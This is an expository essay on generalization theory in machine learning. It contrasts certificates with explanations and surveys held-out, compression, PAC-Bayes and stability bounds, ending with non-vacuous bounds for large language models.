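# Certificates and explanations: two aims of generalization theory, and what each could offer AI alignment

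## What are the two things a theory of generalization can be asked to do?

Generalization theory is the part of machine learning theory that studies how well a model fitted to a set of examples will perform on new ones. It is older than deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, but deep learning made it urgent. Networks with far more adjustable parameters than training examples predicted well on new data, and the standard theory gave no reason to expect that.

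A theory of generalization can be asked for a certificate or an explanation. A certificate is a number, computed for one particular trained model, that the model's error on new data will very probably not exceed. An explanation is an account of why a training method produces models that generalize, and of when it would stop doing so. Both matter for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, because developers can test a system on only finitely many cases and worry about how it will behave in all the others.

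Generalization theory usually studies supervised learning. A training algorithm receives examples, each an input with its correct label (a photograph, say, and the name of the animal in it), and returns a model, which is a function from inputs to predicted labels. Theorists usually assume that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they all come from the same probability distribution and no draw affects another. A loss function scores each prediction. In classification, the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate.

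The population risk of a model is its expected loss on a new example from the distribution that produced its training data. Nobody can compute it, because only samples from the distribution are available. The empirical risk is the average loss on a given finite sample, usually the training data, and is easy to compute. The generalization gap is the population risk minus the empirical risk on the training data. A model with a training error of 1% and a population risk of 8% has a gap of 7 percentage points. Training lowers the empirical risk, but users care about the population risk, so the value of training depends on the gap staying small.

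### A bound from held-out data

The simplest certificate uses data that play no part in training. A developer sets aside *n* labelled examples, trains the model on the rest, and measures its error on the examples set aside. That error is an average over a finite sample and may flatter the model by luck. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the luck. If X₁, …, Xₙ are independent quantities between 0 and 1 with the same mean μ, then the probability that their average falls below μ by *t* or more is at most

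exp(−2nt²).

Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, derives the held-out bound from it in a few lines. Fix the model *f*. Its loss on each held-out example lies between 0 and 1, the losses are independent because the examples are, and the mean of each is the population risk R(*f*). So the probability that the held-out error lies *t* or more below R(*f*) is at most exp(−2nt²). Write δ for the chance of failure that the developer will accept, set exp(−2nt²) equal to δ, and solve for *t*. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the held-out examples,

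R(*f*) ≤ held-out error + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

The confidence level, 1 − δ, describes how the held-out set was sampled, not how often the model is right. At 95% confidence, at most one draw in twenty would produce a held-out set so favourable that the bound fails.

With 10,000 held-out examples and 95% confidence, the margin is √(ln(1/0.05)/20,000), or about 0.012. A model that misclassifies 500 of those examples has a held-out error of 5%, so its certificate is a population risk of at most 6.2%. (Nagarajan states the bound with ln(2/δ), which covers errors in both directions and gives a margin of 0.0136.) Raising the confidence to 99.9% increases the margin only to 0.019, but halving the margin at the same confidence takes four times as many examples. At 95% confidence, the margin is 0.039 with 1,000 examples and 1.22 with a single example. The bound for a single example is vacuous, meaning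 that it is true of any model, because no error rate can exceed 1.

The formula does not include the number of parameters, the architecture or the training method, so a two-line rule and the largest network get the same 0.012. Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017) point out in *Generalization in Deep Learning* that a low error on held-out data supports a guarantee regardless of the model's capacity or the stability of the algorithm that produced it.

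If a developer trains many models and keeps whichever scores best on the held-out data, the margin for a single fixed model no longer applies, because the choice of model depended on those data. The developer can correct for this with *k* candidates by requiring each bound to fail with probability at most δ/*k*. The chance that any of them fails is then at most δ, and the margin becomes √( ln(k/δ) / 2n ). The margin grows slowly with *k* because *k* appears only inside the logarithm. In the example, a thousand candidates raise it from 0.012 to 0.022.

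Kawaguchi and colleagues use a related inequality that accounts for the variance of the loss. For 10,000 examples, 90% confidence and a trillion candidates, they report a worst-case margin of 6.94 percentage points. Their formula actually gives that figure for a billion candidates and about 7.9 points for a trillion, but the conclusion still holds because both margins are far from vacuous. They add that if the search for a good model adapts to the held-out results, the number of candidates *k* has to include every model the search could have reached, even those it never tried.

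### Why the same step fails on the training data

The formula needs held-out examples, which cost money to label and which most developers would rather train on. If it were also valid for training data, 50,000 training examples would give a margin of about 0.005 at 95% confidence, and any network that fit all of them would be certified as roughly 99.5% accurate.

A lookup table is a counterexample. It stores every training example with its label, returns the stored label when it gets a stored input, and guesses at random otherwise. Its training error is zero on any dataset where no input appears twice with different labels, but with ten classes its error on new photographs is about 90%.

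The derivation fails at its first step, "fix the model". Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the model is chosen before the examples are drawn. In training, the examples come first and the model depends on them, so its losses on those examples are no longer independent draws whose mean is the population risk. Nagarajan describes the flaw another way. A dataset is bad for a model if the model's error on it is far below the model's population risk. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the bad datasets for any given model have low total probability, but it does not identify them. An algorithm can therefore return, for every dataset, a model for which that dataset is bad, as the lookup table does.

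The classical remedy is uniform convergence, the property that empirical and population risk are close for every model in a class at once. The two risks are then close for whichever model training selects, except on a single improbable set of bad datasets. For a finite class of *k* models, the argument that divides δ among the models works on training data exactly as it does on held-out data. A neural network with real-valued weights belongs to an infinite class, so theorists replace the number of models with a measure of capacity, roughly the range of labellings the class can fit. In Nagarajan's summary, a standard bound of this kind limits the gap between the two risks to the order of √(p/m) for *p* parameters and *m* training examples. Ignoring constants, the bound is about 4.5 for a network with a million parameters and 50,000 training examples, which is uninformative because the gap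 cannot exceed 1.

Practitioners used to follow the same reasoning by keeping models small, penalizing large weights, or stopping training before the fit became perfect. Deep learning went against each of these habits, and the models still generalized.

### The random-label experiment

Researchers had noticed the tension in the 1990s, but an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2016) brought it to wide attention. Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts the weights in small steps, each computed from a few examples. With the true labels, the networks reached zero training error and did well on the test images. Zhang and colleagues then replaced every training label with one picked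 at random and trained the same networks in the same way. The networks again reached zero training error, but they did no better than guessing on the test images because the random labels held no pattern to find.

The second run shows that the network can memorize. Before it, one could hope that a network's huge capacity was only theoretical, and that natural images and gradient descent would together keep the network away from memorizing solutions. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, says the experiment destroyed this hope, because the network fitted noise even with real images and the usual training method.

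Suppose a capacity bound on the gap depends only on the architecture and the number of examples, and holds for every distribution of data. It must then hold for the run with random labels, where the training error was 0 and the population risk was 90%, so it can hardly be lower than 0.9. The same bound applies to the run with true labels, where the actual gap is small. (For scale, Kawaguchi and colleagues trained a baseline network that classified 92.89% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly.) The two runs used the same network, training method and sample size, so the difference in outcome must come from the labels and how the training method responds to them, which capacity doesn't measure.

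None of this refutes a theorem. As Kawaguchi and colleagues point out, classical upper bounds guarantee a small gap when capacity is small, but leave open what happens when capacity is large. Lower bounds do show that generalization can fail when capacity is large, but only for some worst-case distribution, which photographs of animals need not follow. The puzzle also arises for linear models. The same paper proves that a linear model with more features than training examples can fit any labels and, where a correct linear rule exists, can also bring both training and test error arbitrarily close to zero, even with enormous weights. The same class of models therefore contains both good and bad solutions, and a theory needs to explain why training tends to find the good ones. Theorists call this tendency the method's inductive bias.

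### What a bound is for

Someone who wanted only a certificate could ignore the puzzle, because the held-out bound works for both networks in the experiment. It would put the population risk of the network trained on true labels slightly above its test error and that of the memorizing network near 90%, and it would be right about both. Nagarajan identifies what this bound lacks by separating three reasons to want one, which he calls explanatory, predictive and utilitarian power. The reason for wanting a bound determines which information may go into it and how to judge the result.

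A theory of generalization can be asked to predict how well a network will perform, perhaps in comparison with others. The prediction can use almost any information, including held-out labels. The only objection to using those labels is that they are expensive and might be more useful for training. In a high-stakes application, the bound on performance should be numerically tight. Its absolute value matters less if the aim is only to rank networks.

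Prediction in this sense is broader than certification, as Nagarajan's own predictive method shows. He trains two networks and counts how often they disagree on unlabelled images, which are easy to collect. The disagreement rate often comes close to the test error. For networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with different data, starting weights and data order, the average test error was 33.6% and the average disagreement was 34.8%. On CIFAR-100, which is harder and has a hundred classes, networks that differed only in their starting weights had an average test error of 68.1% but disagreed on just 59.5% of images. The match depends on a statistical property of the trained networks as a group. When a given share of them votes for a class, that class must be correct about that share of the time. Nagarajan has no general account of when this property holds, so the disagreement rate is a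 useful estimate but not a certificate, which also needs an error probability that someone can state in advance.

A researcher with a utilitarian purpose hopes to turn the bound into a better training method, for instance by adding the quantity in the bound to the training objective as a penalty. The bound may use whatever information the improved method will have. It succeeds if the new method trains better models, and Nagarajan advises against pursuing numerical tightness for its own sake.

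A tight bound would be welcome for explanation, but Nagarajan doubts that tightness should be the main criterion. The mathematical tools produce loose constants, and tightening them can lose the insight that motivated the work. He suggests checking whether the bound changes as the real generalization gap changes. The bound should grow when noisier labels widen the gap, but not when the network gets larger, since that does not widen the gap. Getting the effect of training-set size wrong is a more basic defect than missing a small effect of some training setting. He concedes that choosing and weighting such tests is partly subjective. This is a real weakness compared with certificates, which are either valid or not, because two researchers can agree on every number in an explanatory bound and still disagree about what it has explained.

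By these standards, the held-out bound is close to ideal as a certificate. It holds under assumptions that can be stated in one sentence, it is tight, and anyone can tighten it further by collecting more data. But it explains nothing, because the only reason it gives for the model doing well on unseen data is that the model did well on other unseen data. An explanation would have to show how training on one sample can produce a model that does well on another.

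Kawaguchi and colleagues conjecture that deep learning works in part because developers try many architectures and settings and keep those that score well on held-out data, so models that merely memorize are never published. This selection surely happens, but it requires that there be good candidates to find. In the random-label experiment, the same architecture and training method produced a good model from the true labels and a useless one from the shuffled labels, with no search between the two runs.

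Nagarajan states a rule that he says has guided much of the field, mostly without being written down. An explanation of why a learner (the training algorithm with its data) generalized should use "no more information than the learner" had. Bounds computed only from the training data and the resulting weights follow this rule. The held-out bound breaks it because it depends on labels that the training algorithm never received. The rule is meant to exclude empty explanations, in which a held-out measurement is presented as a theory.

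It is fair to ask whether the rule is too strict, and Nagarajan himself does so at the end of his thesis, in a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist. Mathematicians who study linear regression often assume that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, and derive an almost exact test error from properties of the distribution that the learner did not know. The optimist considers such results explanatory, since learning succeeds because the distribution happens to be favourable, whether or not the learner could tell. The pessimist replies with the example of data that fall into tight clusters, each containing one class, and argues that an explanation must show how the learner recovered the clusters from finitely many examples, which pointing to them does not do.

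The pessimist's example seems right when training has to discover the favourable structure; otherwise, the optimist's point seems right. Both positions concern general facts about a distribution, so neither supports the held-out bound, whose only extra information is one model's score on one more sample.

### A priori and a posteriori bounds

This distinction is often confused with the one between a priori and a posteriori bounds. Golikov (2020), in *Notes on Deep Learning Theory*, calls a bound on the gap a posteriori if it depends on the trained model, and a priori if it does not and is therefore available before training. Uniform convergence bounds are a priori in his scheme because they cover every model in the class. The usual PAC-Bayes bound is a posteriori because it grows with the trained model's distance from a prior fixed before anyone has seen the data, although Golikov notes that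 a priori versions exist.

Both a priori and a posteriori bounds can certify or explain, and existing examples cover all four combinations. It is still natural to associate a posteriori bounds with certificates, which are about one finished model, and a priori bounds with explanations, which seem as if they should hold before training starts.

The held-out bound is a posteriori because it adds a margin of 0.012, known before training, to the measured error of the finished model. It certifies without explaining, but much of the work that aims at explanation is also a posteriori. In what Nagarajan calls the indirect approach, researchers train a network, inspect the weights for a desirable property, such as a small norm, and then try to prove that any network with this property has a small gap. The resulting bound depends on the finished weights, so nobody can evaluate it before training. It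 still satisfies the information rule, because the weights come from the training data alone, and a successful proof would identify the feature of trained networks that makes them generalize.

A priori bounds also vary in which aim they serve. The √(p/m) bound for a million-parameter network is available before training, but it is vacuous, so it certifies nothing, and it is identical for true and random labels, so it doesn't explain generalization either. The regression results that divide the optimist from the pessimist are also available before training, and their purpose is explanation. An a priori bound can be an excellent certificate when the class is small. If a hospital chooses among a thousand triage rules that it wrote down beforehand, and tests them all on the same 10,000 past cases, it knows before looking at any case that, with 95% confidence, the population risk of the rule it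 picks will be at most 2.2 percentage points above that rule's error on those cases, provided future patients come from the same distribution.

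## How is a certificate computed for a trained network?

The hospital can certify its triage rule on the same cases it used to choose the rule, because each of the thousand candidate rules gets an equal share of the allowed failure probability. Equal shares don't work for a network with a million 32-bit weights, because the weights have 2^32,000,000 possible settings and each share would be too small to give a useful bound. Two methods instead divide the failure probability unequally, using a scheme the developer fixes before seeing the data. The compression bound favours models with short descriptions, and the PAC-Bayes bound favours whole regions of similar models.

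### The compression bound

The developer first fixes a code that assigns each possible model *f* a string of L(*f*) bits, such that no string is the beginning of another. The quantities 2^(−L(*f*)) then add up to at most 1 over all models, because a sequence of fair coin tosses begins with the string for *f* with probability 2^(−L(*f*)), and no sequence can begin with the strings of two different models.

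The developer then lets the bound for model *f* fail with probability δ·2^(−L(*f*)). By Hoeffding's inequality, the training error of this one model lies *t* or more below its population risk with probability at most exp(−2nt²). Setting the two expressions equal and solving for *t* gives

t = √( (L(*f*) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

The chance that the bound fails for at least one model is no more than the sum of the separate chances (the union bound), and that sum is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training data, every model satisfies

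R(*f*) ≤ training error + √( (L(*f*) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ),

including whichever model training selects. Zhao proves the bound for a finite class by the same two steps. It corresponds to a code that gives all *k* models the same length, log₂ *k* bits.

With 60,000 training examples and 95% confidence, a model of 8,000 bits (one kilobyte) has L ln 2 = 5,545 and ln(1/0.05) of about 3, so the penalty is √(5,548/120,000), or about 0.215. If the model makes no errors on the training data, the certificate guarantees a population risk of at most 21.5%. A model with a million parameters stored at 32 bits each takes 32 million bits, and its penalty of 13.6 makes the bound vacuous. The penalty reaches 1 at about 173,000 bits, a little under three bits per training example. A penalty of 0.05 would require a model of about 430 bits.

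The square-root penalty is larger than necessary for a model with zero training error. If a fixed model's risk is above ε, it gets all *n* examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than exp(−εn). Dividing δ as before then gives a penalty of (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n, or 9.2% for the one-kilobyte model. Zhao includes the finite-class version of this tighter bound.

Unlike a capacity bound, the compression bound distinguishes between true and random labels. Sixty thousand random labels in ten classes contain about 199,000 bits. A network that reproduces all the labels could be used to recover them from the images, so except by rare luck its description cannot be much shorter than the labels themselves. Its penalty is therefore at least about 1.07. A network that fits true labels may have a far shorter description, because true labels follow a pattern.

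To apply the bound, a developer typically trains a network, rounds its weights to a few values, drops the least important weights, encodes the result and counts the bits. The developer may try several codes if each description starts with a few bits that identify the code. More aggressive rounding lowers the penalty but raises the training error, so the best certificate comes from an intermediate amount of rounding. The certificate applies to the compressed network, whose errors may differ from those of the original.

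### The PAC-Bayes bound

Counting bits suits models that can be listed, but real-valued weights form a continuum. David McAllester's PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bound, introduced in the late 1990s, handles them with probability distributions. The developer fixes a distribution P over models, the prior, before seeing the data. After training, they choose another distribution Q, the posterior, which may depend on the data in any way. Despite the names, P need not express anyone's beliefs and Q need not come from Bayes' rule. A poor choice of P makes the bound loose, but it stays valid.

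The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q has moved from P. It is the average, over models drawn from Q, of the logarithm of the ratio between Q's density and P's. Write R(Q) for the average population risk of models drawn from Q, and R̂(Q) for their average training error. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of *n* training examples, every posterior Q satisfies

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n ).

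This is the compression bound with KL(Q‖P) in place of L ln 2 and a slightly larger logarithm. If P gives a model probability 2^(−L) and Q puts all its weight on that model, KL(Q‖P) equals L ln 2.

The proof replaces the union bound with an average. Let kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), which measures how far an observed error rate *q* lies from a true rate *p*. For a model fixed in advance, the quantity exp(n·kl(training error‖population risk)) has an expectation of at most 2√n over datasets. Averaging it over models drawn from P leaves that limit unchanged, because P does not depend on the data. A non-negative quantity exceeds its expectation by a factor of 1/δ with probability at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the average over P is at most 2√n/δ. The last step moves from P to Q. For any function of the model, the average over Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm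 of the average, over P, of the function's exponential. It follows that

kl(R̂(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n,

and the square-root form follows from the inequality 2(q − p)² ≤ kl(q‖p). In practice, researchers skip this last simplification and solve numerically for the largest R(Q) that the kl form allows, which gives a much better bound when errors are rare.

The bound covers a randomized network, which draws new weights from Q for every prediction. Under a continuous prior, any single setting of the weights has probability zero, so a posterior concentrated on one network has infinite divergence and the bound is useless. A spread-out posterior has a smaller divergence. Suppose that P and Q are both Gaussian, with independent weights and the same centre, and that one weight has a standard deviation of 1 under P. If its standard deviation under Q is 0.001, the weight adds 6.4 to the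 divergence. At 0.1 it adds 1.8, and at 1 it adds nothing. The certificate is therefore good when most weights can vary widely without spoiling the predictions on the training data.

### The first bounds for large networks

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017), Dziugaite and Roy obtained what they believed were the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with more parameters than training examples. They extended a method that John Langford and Rich Caruana had applied in 2001 to networks with two hidden units.

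Dziugaite and Roy trained networks to distinguish the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using 55,000 images from the MNIST dataset. They used networks with between 326,000 and 2.4 million parameters and trained them until the training error was almost zero. They then built a Gaussian posterior around the trained weights, with a separate variance for each weight. The prior was a Gaussian centred on the random initial weights, which is legitimate because those weights do not depend on the data. A second round of gradient descent adjusted the posterior's centre and variances to minimize the bound. The posterior covers infinitely many networks, so they estimated its average training error from a sample of 150,000 and added a small allowance for sampling error.

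For a network with 471,000 parameters, the divergence was 5,144 nats (about 7,400 bits), or about 0.01 nats per weight. The randomized network had a training error of 2.8% and a test error of 3.4%, and its certificate was 16.1% at 96.5% confidence. The square-root form would have given about 24.5% from the same numbers. The bounds for the other networks trained on true labels ranged from 17.0% to 22.3%. When Dziugaite and Roy trained a network on random labels, the divergence rose to 201,131 and the bound to 135.2%. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so the method gave the memorizing network no certificate, as it should.

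These numbers were remarkable for 2017, but a user could have obtained tighter bounds from held-out test images, which Dziugaite and Roy put at around 3%.

### Learning the prior from part of the data

Most of the looseness came from the prior. It was centred on the random initial weights, which are far from any good solution, and the divergence grows with that distance. In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) reduced the distance by learning the prior from data. They trained an ordinary network on half of the 60,000 MNIST training images and centred the prior on its weights. They then trained the posterior on all 60,000 images and computed the certificate on the half that the prior had not seen. This is valid because the prior is independent of the images used to compute the bound.

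They also trained on objectives derived from PAC-Bayes bounds, including a new one that is tighter when the loss is small. A small convolutional network (a type designed for images) had a certificate of 1.55% and a test error of 1.04%. With the prior centred on random weights, the same architecture and objective gave a certificate of 21.65% and a test error of 5.13%. The ordinary network they trained for comparison had a test error of 0.92%. The data-free prior therefore also reduced accuracy, because the prior was poor and training had to keep the posterior near it. Giving the divergence less weight during training reduced the test error to 3.05% but raised the certificate to 28.24%.

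On MNIST, the network at the centre of the learned prior already had a test error of 1.04% before the posterior was trained, and the divergence per example was only 0.0001. The second half of the data therefore contributed almost nothing to training and acted as a held-out set for a network trained on the first half. This seems more modest than "self-certified learning", in which all the data serve both to train a model and to certify it, and for which Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues describe the method as promising. If the prior network's error on those 30,000 held-out images matched its test error, a Chernoff bound (a held-out bound in the kl form, sharper than Hoeffding's when errors are rare) would certify it at about 1.2%, which is better than 1.55%.

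On CIFAR-10 the posterior improved on the prior more often, by up to about two percentage points when the prior was trained on only half the data. The best results came from training the prior on 70% of the data, and then the improvement was small again. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) also concludes that on tasks as complex as CIFAR-10 this approach becomes equivalent to splitting the data into training and test sets, but with the added complication of PAC-Bayes.

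### Certifying the network that people use

Developers rarely deploy a network that draws new weights for each prediction. They would rather use a single network, such as the one at the posterior mean, which may well perform better. In the MNIST experiment with a random prior, the mean network had a test error of 2.57%, half that of the randomized network, but the certificate did not cover the mean network.

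The Jensen gap is the average loss of the randomized network minus the loss of the mean network. The developer can estimate it on the training data but doesn't know its population value. The PAC-Bayes bound limits the population risk of the randomized network, so transferring the bound to the mean network requires showing that the Jensen gap is not much smaller on new data than on the training data. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, identify the training value of the gap minus its population value as the exact penalty for derandomizing. They bound this penalty for smooth losses using Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of functions can fit random noise. The result depends on how sharply the network's outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The penalty is itself a generalization gap, and controlling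 it brings back the uniform convergence that PAC-Bayes was supposed to avoid.

*Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) computes its certificate using a nearest-neighbour classifier rather than the network's weights. This classifier labels a new image according to the training images whose representations in the network's last hidden layer are most similar to its own. The network can be wrong only where this classifier is wrong or where the two disagree, so the certificate is the sum of the classifier's error, the rate of disagreement, and a term for the stability of training. For a ResNet-18, a common image network, trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the certificate is within 8.0 percentage points of the test error. The paper claims this is the tightest certificate so far for a deterministic network with unmodified training.

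Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, also want to certify the trained network as it is. They object to compression because nothing limits how much the compressed network's errors can differ from the original's. Their method divides the space of inputs into 200 regions, independently of the training data, and counts the training examples in each. The bound is the training error plus a penalty computed from these counts. They applied the method to 30 networks, with up to 645 million parameters, trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in a thousand classes. All the bounds were below 56% at a stated confidence of 95%. With the best choice of regions, a vision transformer with a test error of 20.3% received a bound of 30.0%.

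The theorem behind these certificates cannot be right as stated. The penalty depends on the counts, the sample size and the confidence level, but not on the network. When Than and Phan placed the regions at random, each of the 30 bounds equalled the network's training error plus 36.65 percentage points. The theorem assumes only i.i.d. examples and a bounded loss, and it allows the model to depend on the training data, so it also applies to a lookup table that stores the ImageNet training set. The table's training error is zero, so the bound would put its population risk at 36.65% or less. But on new photographs the table guesses among a thousand classes and is wrong 99.9% of the time.

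Judging from the proof sketch, Than and Phan's argument seems to fail because they treat the model as fixed, bound its error, and average over models at the end. Once the model is known, the examples used to train it are no longer fresh draws from the distribution, which is also why Hoeffding's inequality doesn't work on training data. All 30 bounds lie above the measured test errors, but adding a large constant to the training error would often give a number above the test error too. Without a further condition that excludes memorizing models, the bounds are not certificates.

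### Verifying that training is stable

A training method is stable if replacing one training example barely changes the losses of the resulting model. Stability limits the generalization gap because, on average over training sets, the gap equals how much the loss on a new example falls when it replaces a training example. Earlier researchers proved stability by hand, under assumptions that deep networks violate, such as convex losses.

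*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) computes it with formal verification instead. The tool follows training step by step and maintains an interval for each weight. The interval contains every value the weight could have reached if someone had replaced up to *k* training examples with arbitrary others. Running a test input through the network with these intervals as weights then gives a range that contains every possible loss on that input. The intervals may be wider than necessary.

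Stability around one dataset gives no information about other datasets from the same distribution. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker therefore also examine datasets further from the observed one, discount them exponentially by the number of examples that differ, and prove that the resulting quantity is unlikely to be misleadingly small for the observed sample. They report bounds orders of magnitude tighter than earlier bounds that are also provably valid. The experiments cover small networks and classification layers trained on top of image and language models. The bounds loosen as networks get deeper, because the intervals widen at each layer.

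Their main theorem bounds the average gap over all training sets of the same size. A developer has one training set and one model, whose gap may be well above that average, so the theorem describes the training procedure and does not certify the model. An appendix bounds the gap of the observed model, but this bound multiplies a worst-case stability term by 1 + √(2n ln(1/δ)). For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, that factor is about 246, so the stability term would have to be below 0.004 for the bound on an error rate to be below 100%. The variant that Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker use on realistic data also needs a validation set kept out of training, and those examples could be used to bound the trained model's error rate directly.

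### Training-data certificates against held-out ones

The table compares the PAC-Bayes certificates with the bounds that the standard 10,000 test images would support for the same randomized networks at the same 96.5% confidence. The first held-out bound is Dziugaite and Roy's approximate figure. The others follow from the reported test errors and the Chernoff bound.

| Experiment | Examples in the certificate | Test error | Certificate | Held-out bound |
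|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy, two-class MNIST | 55,000 | 3.4% | 16.1% | around 3% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, MNIST, random prior | 60,000 | 5.1% | 21.7% | 5.7% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, MNIST, learned prior | 30,000 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, CIFAR-10, learned prior | 15,000 | 14.8% | 16.7% | 15.7% |

The held-out bound is tighter in every comparison and uses fewer examples. The training-data certificates come close only when the prior has already learned most of what can be learned. ImageNet gives a similar comparison, even ignoring the flaw in the theorem. Than and Phan's best regions come from the ImageNet validation set, which has 50,000 images. Used as an ordinary held-out set, those images would give a bound of about 20.9% for the vision transformer, compared with 30.0% for the bound that uses those regions.

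The case for training-data certificates is stronger when labels are scarce. With 200 labelled examples, a developer who holds out 50 loses a quarter of the training data and gets a Hoeffding margin of 17 percentage points at 95% confidence. A PAC-Bayes bound with a divergence of 3 has a penalty of 15 points and lets the developer train on all 200. But a divergence that small requires a very good prior, and some held-out bounds are tighter than Hoeffding's. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) investigated how tight PAC-Bayes bounds could be in principle, using small synthetic classification problems. PAC-Bayes could match the held-out Chernoff bound but was looser than the binomial tail bound, which uses the exact probability of seeing so few held-out errors at each possible error rate. *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021) takes up the same question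 for neural networks and datasets of different sizes. It argues for PAC-Bayes because the network can learn from every example, rather than because the bound is tighter.

When held-out data are available, a training-data certificate usually doesn't give a tighter bound than the held-out data do. A developer can compute both bounds, let each fail with probability δ/2, and report the smaller. With 10,000 held-out examples, splitting δ this way raises the Hoeffding margin only from 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points, but the held-out bound will nearly always be the smaller one.

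A certificate computed on the training data still has advantages over a held-out one. It can cover a final model trained on all the data, whereas a held-out certificate doesn't cover the new model a developer gets by retraining on everything. It can also help developers choose settings. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues compared more than 600 runs on a reduced MNIST training set and found that networks with lower certificates tended to have lower test errors, so they used the certificate to choose their settings and needed no validation set. The training-data certificate's penalty depends only on the training data, the prior and the resulting model, so it satisfies Nagarajan's information rule, which the held-out bound breaks.

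## How far do certificates reach for large language models?

A large language model (LLM) is a network trained to predict text, which is split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, based on the preceding tokens (the context). Its usual loss is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is in nats for natural logarithms and in bits for base 2, and one nat is 1.44 bits. The vocabulary of GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, has 50,257 tokens. Guessing uniformly among them gives a loss of 10.8 nats, or 15.6 bits, on any text, so a bound at or above that figure is vacuous.

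The compression bound does not apply directly to large language models. It assumes independent examples, but the tokens of a document depend on one another. It also assumes a bounded loss, but the log loss is unbounded because a model can give the actual next token a probability close to zero.

### Documents as data points

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2024), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues published the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models. They treated each document as one example, whose loss is the average log loss of its tokens, and assumed that documents are independent draws from one source. To limit the loss, they certified a smoothed model, which mixes the network's predictions with a small share α of uniform guessing. Every token then has probability at least α/V, where V is the vocabulary size, so the loss cannot exceed log₂(V/α).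 With α = 0.1 and GPT-2's vocabulary, the limit is 18.9 bits, and smoothing adds at most 0.15 bits to the loss on any token.

The penalty in the compression bound now grows in proportion to the range of the loss, and the number of documents replaces *n*. Suppose the corpus has ten million documents and the loss has a range of 19 bits. Keeping the penalty to 2 bits then limits the model's description to about 320,000 bits. The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, so this allows about one bit for every 390 parameters.

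Rounding the weights of a finished model can't come close to this. Lotfi and colleagues instead trained models to be compressible from the start. Their method, SubLoRA, begins with random weights, which anyone can reproduce from a short seed, and allows only a small family of changes to them. The change to each selected weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA). A fixed random projection generates the entries of all the thin matrices from one short vector. The model's description consists of that vector, with its entries rounded to a few levels, and some settings.

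The training data was OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with 9 billion tokens. The best bound for the 124-million-parameter model was 12.12 bits per token. This certificate guarantees that the probability the model gives the correct token has a geometric mean of at least about 1 in 4,450 on new documents from the same source, compared with 1 in 50,257 for uniform guessing. Larger models, with up to 849 million parameters, had bounds between 11.95 and 12.10 bits per token.

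Few people would want to use the certified model. Its loss on validation text was 10.53 bits, and it often wrote ungrammatical sentences. The same architecture trained normally had a loss of 4.35 bits, but its bound was 70.76 bits.

### Tokens as data points

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) made such severe compression unnecessary by counting tokens instead of documents. For a fixed model, the proof compares the loss on each token in the corpus with the expected loss if that token were drawn again after the same context. The difference has a mean of zero whatever came before, so the running sum of these differences is a martingale. Azuma's inequality bounds this sum as Hoeffding's inequality bounds a sum of independent terms. Dividing the failure probability among the models according to their code lengths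 then gives the compression bound again, with *n* equal to the number of tokens.

With billions of data points, ordinary quantization is enough to certify a model. It stores each weight in a few bits, and developers already use it to make models cheaper to run. Lotfi and colleagues could therefore certify quantized versions of public models that write good text, including LLaMA2-70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model. They measured the losses of the LLaMA2 models on Amber, a public dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens.

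| Certified model | Data | Counted as examples | Bound, bits per token | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M, trained with SubLoRA | OpenWebText | documents | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 124M, quantized | OpenWebText | tokens | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 774M, quantized | OpenWebText | tokens | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2-7B, 2 bits per weight | Amber | tokens | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2-13B, 2 bits per weight | Amber | tokens | 4.51 | 14.97 |
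| LLaMA2-70B, 2 bits per weight | Amber | tokens | 6.39 | 14.97 |

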